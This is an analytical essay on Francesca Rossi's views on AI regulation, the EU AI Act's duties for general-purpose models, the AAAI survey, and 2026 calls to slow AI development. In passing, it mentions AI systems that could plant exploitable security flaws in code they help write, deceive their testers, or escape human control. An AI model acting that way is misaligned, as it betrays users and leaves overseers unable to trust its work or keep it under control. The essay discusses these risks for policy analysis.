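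This is a good reason to test applications, but a weaker reason to leave the foundation model alone. If the model's training data contain few pictures of dark skin, every product built on it may inherit the weakness, and the hospital may have no access to those data. Rossi did include the people who train foundation models in her chain of duties, and she and Montgomery had already written that trust must begin with the creation of the models and the choice of data.

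Rossi did not expect legislation to be enough, because technology changes faster than parliaments can act. She thought companies would also need training, internal checks and honest statements of what their products cannot do. She believed AI experts could not identify all the risks alone, so she wanted civil society, users and scholars of technology to take part, even if consultation seemed slow. She called value alignment an open problem and pointed to research like her own, which combines machine learning with explicit logic.

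### When the danger is in the model

Rossi had argued more sharply for use-based rules in the Radio Davos interview. European lawmakers were then debating how the AI Act should treat large language models, and some wanted to classify them as risky regardless of use. She called this "a big mistake" that would hold back innovation in Europe without making deployed AI more responsible. She argued that a regulator could not tell which bias to test for without knowing the context.

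But bias is an unusually favourable example for her. The harm a biased model does depends heavily on its use, while some abilities are dangerous in almost any setting. An evaluator can test whether a model can break into computer networks, or competently help with a biological weapon, without knowing who will buy it. Criminals who use a model for these purposes will not register their use as a high-risk application, and a thief who copies the model can remove the original product's limits.

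In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) warned of such dangers. In passages quoted by Common Dreams, they described autonomous systems that plan, act and pursue goals, and warned that people might be unable to control any with bad goals. Future systems might plant security flaws in the software they help to write and later exploit them. The danger could then arise while a model is helping with an ordinary, low-risk programming job.

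The interview's host, Robin Pomeroy, described a user who had asked a chatbot how to kill as many people as possible with $100 and received an answer. Rossi called this misuse and said that IBM reduced the problem by building systems for specific business tasks instead of open-ended conversation. But she also thought that developers should embed appropriate responses in the language models themselves. Existing protections were mostly filters that developers added to finished models, and she expected that better ones would have to be part of building the model, which only its developer can do. Although she wanted this technical fix in the model, she wanted the law to act mainly further down the chain.

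She did accept legal duties of transparency and disclosure for model developers. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, goes further. It keeps the approach she liked for high-risk uses, including recruitment, her own example. It also has two tiers of separate rules for general-purpose models. All developers of these models must publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Most must also document the model and inform the companies that build on it, with some exemptions for open-source models. These duties are close to what Rossi had accepted.

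The second tier covers models with "systemic risk", those whose advanced capabilities could cause serious harm on a large scale. Developers must test these models, including by trying to provoke failures, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can designate others. The duties took effect in August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission could enforce them with fines from August 2026. In the Act's preamble, lawmakers included both extreme risks, such as weapons of mass destruction, hacking and loss of human control, and present ones, such as discrimination and disinformation, as examples of systemic risk.

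Part of Rossi's criticism still applies to this design, because the number of operations is a poor measure of danger. A better training method could produce the same abilities with less computing. But this is a reason to choose models for testing in some other way, not to test applications alone. Her own principle of duties by role supports the second tier. If each participant should answer for what it can control, the developer of a foundation model should answer for the model's dangerous abilities, because a hospital or a recruitment firm can neither measure nor remove most of them.

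### IBM's interest

A sceptic could object that Rossi's position suits her employer. IBM sells AI to businesses, along with software for monitoring it, so strict rules on how AI is used give customers a reason to buy that software. Light rules on models also spare IBM some costs as a developer. Rossi's public statements do little to answer this objection. She and Montgomery described IBM's governance platform in their article against the pause, and in her evidence to parliament she cited watsonx, an IBM product with a governance component, as an example of responsible AI.

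One reply is that the presidents signed their letter in a personal capacity and noted that their views were not necessarily those of their institutions. Fourteen of the nineteen gave a university as their affiliation, and only Rossi gave IBM. This is a fair defence of the presidents' letter, but not of everything else she said that year. In her testimony and in the article with Montgomery, Rossi wrote openly as IBM's head of AI ethics. The academics endorsed a few words about regulating applications. They did not reject a pause or duties on models, and Selman had signed the letter demanding a pause.

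Booch held a senior position at IBM and signed the pause letter, so such a position did not oblige anyone to oppose it. Rossi had also worked on ethical limits for specific decisions since her FLI grant, long before IBM sold watsonx, though she was an IBM employee for most of the grant project.

Commercial interests were at least as visible among the extinction statement's supporters. Time noted that many of its leading signatories held powerful positions at AI laboratories and the technology companies that fund them. Emily Bender, a University of Washington linguist who co-wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, accused "AI bros" of pointing at a monster to distract people from their own practices, such as data theft and the spread of bias. A financial interest is not enough to dismiss either Rossi's case for use-based rules or the executives' warning about extinction. Rossi's interest is, however,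 a reason to check her reasoning, which is weakest where she generalizes from bias to every other risk a model may carry.

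## Calls to slow AI development, 2024 to 2026

On 8 February 2024, the World AI Cannes Festival held a fifty-minute debate titled "Should we slow down research on AI?" The programme lists Rossi as a speaker but does not assign sides. In 2023 she had told Radio Davos that research should go faster, but the listing is not evidence that she repeated this in Cannes.

### The AAAI panel and its survey

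From summer 2024 to spring 2025, Rossi chaired a panel of 24 experienced researchers on the future of their field, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). AAAI (2025) published the panel's report in March 2025, with a chapter on each of 17 topics, including AI ethics and safety, and artificial general intelligence (AGI). The panel set out to "define the current trends and the research challenges still ahead", as quoted in CCC's *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025), a similar exercise by an American computing research body. This aim did not require the panel to rank present harms against existential risk.

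The panel also surveyed other researchers, and 475 replied. About 67% of them worked in universities and 53% in North America, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. AAAI reports four results on AGI:

- 76% thought that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce it.
- 77% preferred to aim for systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, while 23% preferred to pursue AGI directly.
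- 82% thought AGI should be publicly owned even if a private company developed it.
- 70% opposed halting research aimed at AGI until fully safe ways to control it exist.

The last result is weaker evidence against a slowdown than it looks. Hardly any technology is "fully safe", so a respondent could reject that condition and still want laboratories to train their largest models more slowly. The sample also included relatively few people from the companies that build those models.

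These percentages measure the opinions of the survey's respondents, not Rossi's own. She chaired the panel, a separate and much smaller group whose members included Stuart Russell, a signatory of the pause letter. Some coverage confused the two groups. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* attributed the scepticism to "a panel of hundreds" of researchers, although the hundreds were survey respondents.

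Part of that scepticism is now out of date. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, enough for a gold medal. Earlier that year, it was reasonable to expect that systems built on language models would stall well short of difficult mathematical proofs. The result doesn't show that the 76% were wrong about scaling, because developers have also changed how they train models, and mathematics is only one of the tasks that AGI would have to master. But the expectation that progress was about to stall is no longer a reason to put off work on very capable systems.

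### A proposed ban on superintelligence

In October 2025 FLI published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for it. The proposed ban has no fixed end date, unlike the six-month pause requested in the pause letter, but it covers much less because companies could keep improving ordinary products.

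It is unclear whether Rossi signed. Her long association with FLI doesn't indicate that she did, because she opposed its pause letter in 2023 while on its scientific advisory board. The AAAI survey doesn't show what her colleagues would think of the ban either, because a researcher might want to continue work towards human-level AI but refuse to go far beyond it.

### The companies ask for a slowdown

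In September 2026 the calls came from the companies that build the most capable models. *Il potere di decidere chi rallenta* ("The power to decide who slows down"; Cerra, 2026) reports that on 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published a long essay asking the industry to increase its models' capabilities more slowly, and that others joined him within hours. The day before, Bloomberg had reported that OpenAI was considering a slowdown. Euronews' *I colossi dell'IA intensificano gli appelli alla frenata* (2026) linked these appeals to fear of losing control of AI. By 17 September slowing down was the most widely shared proposal among AI companies for reducing safety risks, according to Il Post's *Cosa vuol dire rallentare le AI* (2026), which added that a voluntary slowdown without laws would be difficult.

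Governments were less keen to slow AI development. Donald Trump argued that slowing down would favour China. A Chinese minister called the appeal alarmist and urged faster work on controls instead, according to ANSA's *Cina*.

The companies' motives also drew suspicion. Cerra remarked that no manufacturer fits a speed limiter to a slow car, and that fitting one certifies that the car is powerful. A company that asks for restraint is also advertising that its technology is powerful enough to need restraining, and the leading companies may hope to decide who slows down and when. Like IBM in 2023, these companies had a commercial interest in what they asked for.

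### The Formiche interview

Rossi commented on these events in an interview with the Italian magazine Formiche, published on 7 October 2026 as *Chi saprà costruire fiducia vincerà la sfida dell'IA* ("Whoever can build trust will win the AI challenge"). The interviewer, Covato (2026), observed that much of the debate concerned future risks and asked which of them were already present but underestimated.

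Rossi first discussed discrimination, saying that systems that learn from data can reproduce and amplify inequalities in employment, credit and health care, often in ways that are hard to detect. On information, she worried less about false content than about people's declining confidence that they can establish what is true. Her third risk, "perhaps the most underestimated", was that people who rely on machines too much or too uncritically may gradually lose their capacity to judge, learn and decide. She added workforce preparation as a concern, because people talk much more about how many jobs AI will transform than about how to train workers and redesign their roles.

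This list is broader than the one she gave the Italian parliament in 2023, which focused on faults in the systems, such as bias, opacity and data leaks. Three of the four risks she named in 2026 would remain even if the software worked as intended. For example, doctors who use a reliable medical program can still lose their skills through lack of practice.

The loss of human judgement begins with products people already use, but its worst effects would come later, if people had to oversee much more capable systems after years of letting machines decide for them. Someone worried about existential risk has as much reason as Rossi to want to prevent it. Preventing it would serve both priorities, and Toby Walsh had made the same argument about value alignment in 2017.

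Rossi's answer does not show that these risks should take priority over the danger of losing control. She named present risks because Covato had asked for them, and a risk that people underestimate can still be smaller than one they estimate correctly.

Rossi also mentioned loss of control when Covato asked whether competition between the United States and China made shared rules harder to reach. She replied that dialogue was complicated but not impossible, because the two countries have concrete interests in common. She said no country wants systems that escape control, that someone uses for large-scale cyberattacks, or that destabilise the information environment. She thought agreement was possible especially on technical matters, such as international standards, testing methods and the sharing of safety practices, with organisations like the OECD and the United Nations involved. In her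 view, technical standards have often crossed political divisions because they meet practical needs on both sides.

Rossi did not list loss of control in her 2023 testimony, but she later named it first among the dangers that countries want to avoid. She was describing what governments want and did not estimate how likely the danger is.

Rossi's claim about shared interests is strongest for loss of control, because a system that escapes control also threatens the country that built it. By contrast, a government may be willing to use AI for cyberattacks on its rivals or to spread false stories abroad, as long as nobody does the same to it. The Chinese minister's reaction fits her view fairly well, since he rejected a slowdown while asking for more controls.

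Rossi also told Covato that safety and competitiveness do not have to be balanced against each other. She expects the real competitive advantage in the coming years to come from systems people can trust rather than from the most powerful models. This is plausible where the customer suffers if the product fails. A bank that buys a credit-scoring program may face lawsuits if the program discriminates, so it has reason to pay more for one that doesn't.

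The argument that safety is profitable is much weaker when the harm falls on people other than the customer. A company that buys an AI model for its call centre gains almost nothing from the model's refusal to help a stranger make a biological weapon, and has little reason to pay for months of extra testing. Human extinction is the extreme case, since nearly all the victims would have had no part in the sale. If safety were reliably profitable, AI companies would also need less outside help to slow down. Yet according to Zazoom's *Per rallentare la corsa all'IA* (2026), which carries an article from the Italian paper Linkiesta, the heads of some AI companies are asking governments to step in, while competition between developers makes restraint difficult.

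### Is a slowdown impossible?

On 26 November, Rossi spoke in Rome at a conference on digital change organised by the news agency Adnkronos, whose programme lists her subject as research and artificial intelligence (Adnkronos, 2026). In answer to the companies' proposals, she said, "Stopping or slowing a global process is impossible" (Pulcini, 2026, *Rossi (Ibm): "Rallentare lo sviluppo dell'Ai è impossibile"*). She also said that some people may agree with a slowdown and others may not, according to Zazoom's partial copy of the Adnkronos story (*Rossi Ibm*, 2026).

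In 2023, Rossi and Christina Montgomery had argued that a pause would cause more harm, but in Rome she objected that it could not be done. Even if she is right, slowing down could still be desirable. A doctor may be right that a patient should give up smoking while knowing that he never will, and that knowledge is a reason to look for the next best measure.

The strength of the claim depends on what "impossible" means. Few people dispute that no single company or country can stop AI development everywhere, but public policy can clearly change its pace in some places. Rossi assumed this in 2023 when she warned that strict rules on language models would hold back innovation in Europe. Because only a few companies train the most capable models, a slowdown among them would delay the most advanced systems even if everyone else carried on. But the others might then catch up, which is Trump's objection.

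Scientists have agreed to hold back research across borders at least once. In 1974, leading biologists asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Researchers largely complied, and the work resumed under safety rules after a meeting at Asilomar in 1975. But they were a small community that depended heavily on public money, and no company had yet invested billions in the result. The example shows that scientists can slow a global process, but it is much weaker evidence that AI companies can.

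A simple calculation shows what a slowdown between two rival countries would depend on. Suppose that racing ahead is worth 10 to a country if all goes well, and that losing control of AI would cost it 100. Let *p* be the probability that racing ends in loss of control. If the rival holds back, the expected value of racing is

10(1 − *p*) − 100*p*

against 0 for holding back as well. The result is positive when *p* is below about 9% and negative when it is higher. A government that puts the risk at 5% will race even if its rival is willing to stop. One that puts it at 15% would rather hold back, provided it trusts the rival to do the same. If the rival is going to race regardless, restraint gives up the prize and leaves most of the danger in place.

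The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates that feasibility depends partly on belief and trust, which can change. Governments have more reason to agree to a slowdown if they come to see loss of control as likely, and they can keep an agreement more easily if they can check each other's compliance. Such checks would need tools like the testing methods and technical standards that Rossi recommended in October. Her two statements are compatible, since a country gives up little by adopting a common test but may give up a great deal by delaying its best model. Still, success with common tests would make a slowdown less hopeless. Repeating that a slowdown is impossible may make it harder to achieve, because each side then has a reason to expect the other to race.

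A partial slowdown could also be useful. The Linkiesta article suggests the fight against money laundering as a model. Countries write common standards into their own laws, banks must identify their customers and report suspicious transfers, and foreign banks are more cautious about business from countries that fall short. The equivalent for AI might be a duty on sellers of chips and computing time to know who is buying very large amounts and why. Criminals still launder money, so such rules can't be expected to stop a determined government, but they make evasion harder without requiring every country to agree first.

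### Capabilities and governance

In Rome, Rossi also objected that people who want to slow the development of new capabilities think of that development as detached from the development of governance. She proposed building governance into the process instead.

Rossi's objection to relying on delay alone is a good one, because extra time reduces risk only if someone uses it. A laboratory that waited six months and then trained the same model with the same safeguards would have done little to reduce risk. At IBM, Rossi has also tried to make ethical review part of developing and selling a product. But her objection applies only to proposals that treat delay as sufficient, and the pause letter's signatories had asked developers to spend the pause writing safety protocols.

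It applies even less to a plan that makes the pace of development depend on the safeguards. Anthropic adopted such a plan, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company defined levels of dangerous ability, set out the safeguards each level would require, and promised to pause training if its models' abilities advanced faster than those safeguards. The policy ties progress on capabilities to progress on governance by design.

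Rossi's view is close to the principle that developers should have working safeguards before going further. If governance is really part of development, some models must fail a check, and their developers must then wait. IBM's ethics board can already refuse a sale for such reasons.

Rossi has mostly wanted strict scrutiny when a company deploys a system for a particular use, while Anthropic's safety levels concerned what a model can do, whatever its use. A check at deployment may come too late if a model can deceive its testers or thieves can copy it before it is sold. In the remarks from Rome that Adnkronos quoted, Rossi did not say what a developer should do when such a model is ready before its safeguards are. Anthropic said in 2023 that the developer should pause until the safeguards were ready.
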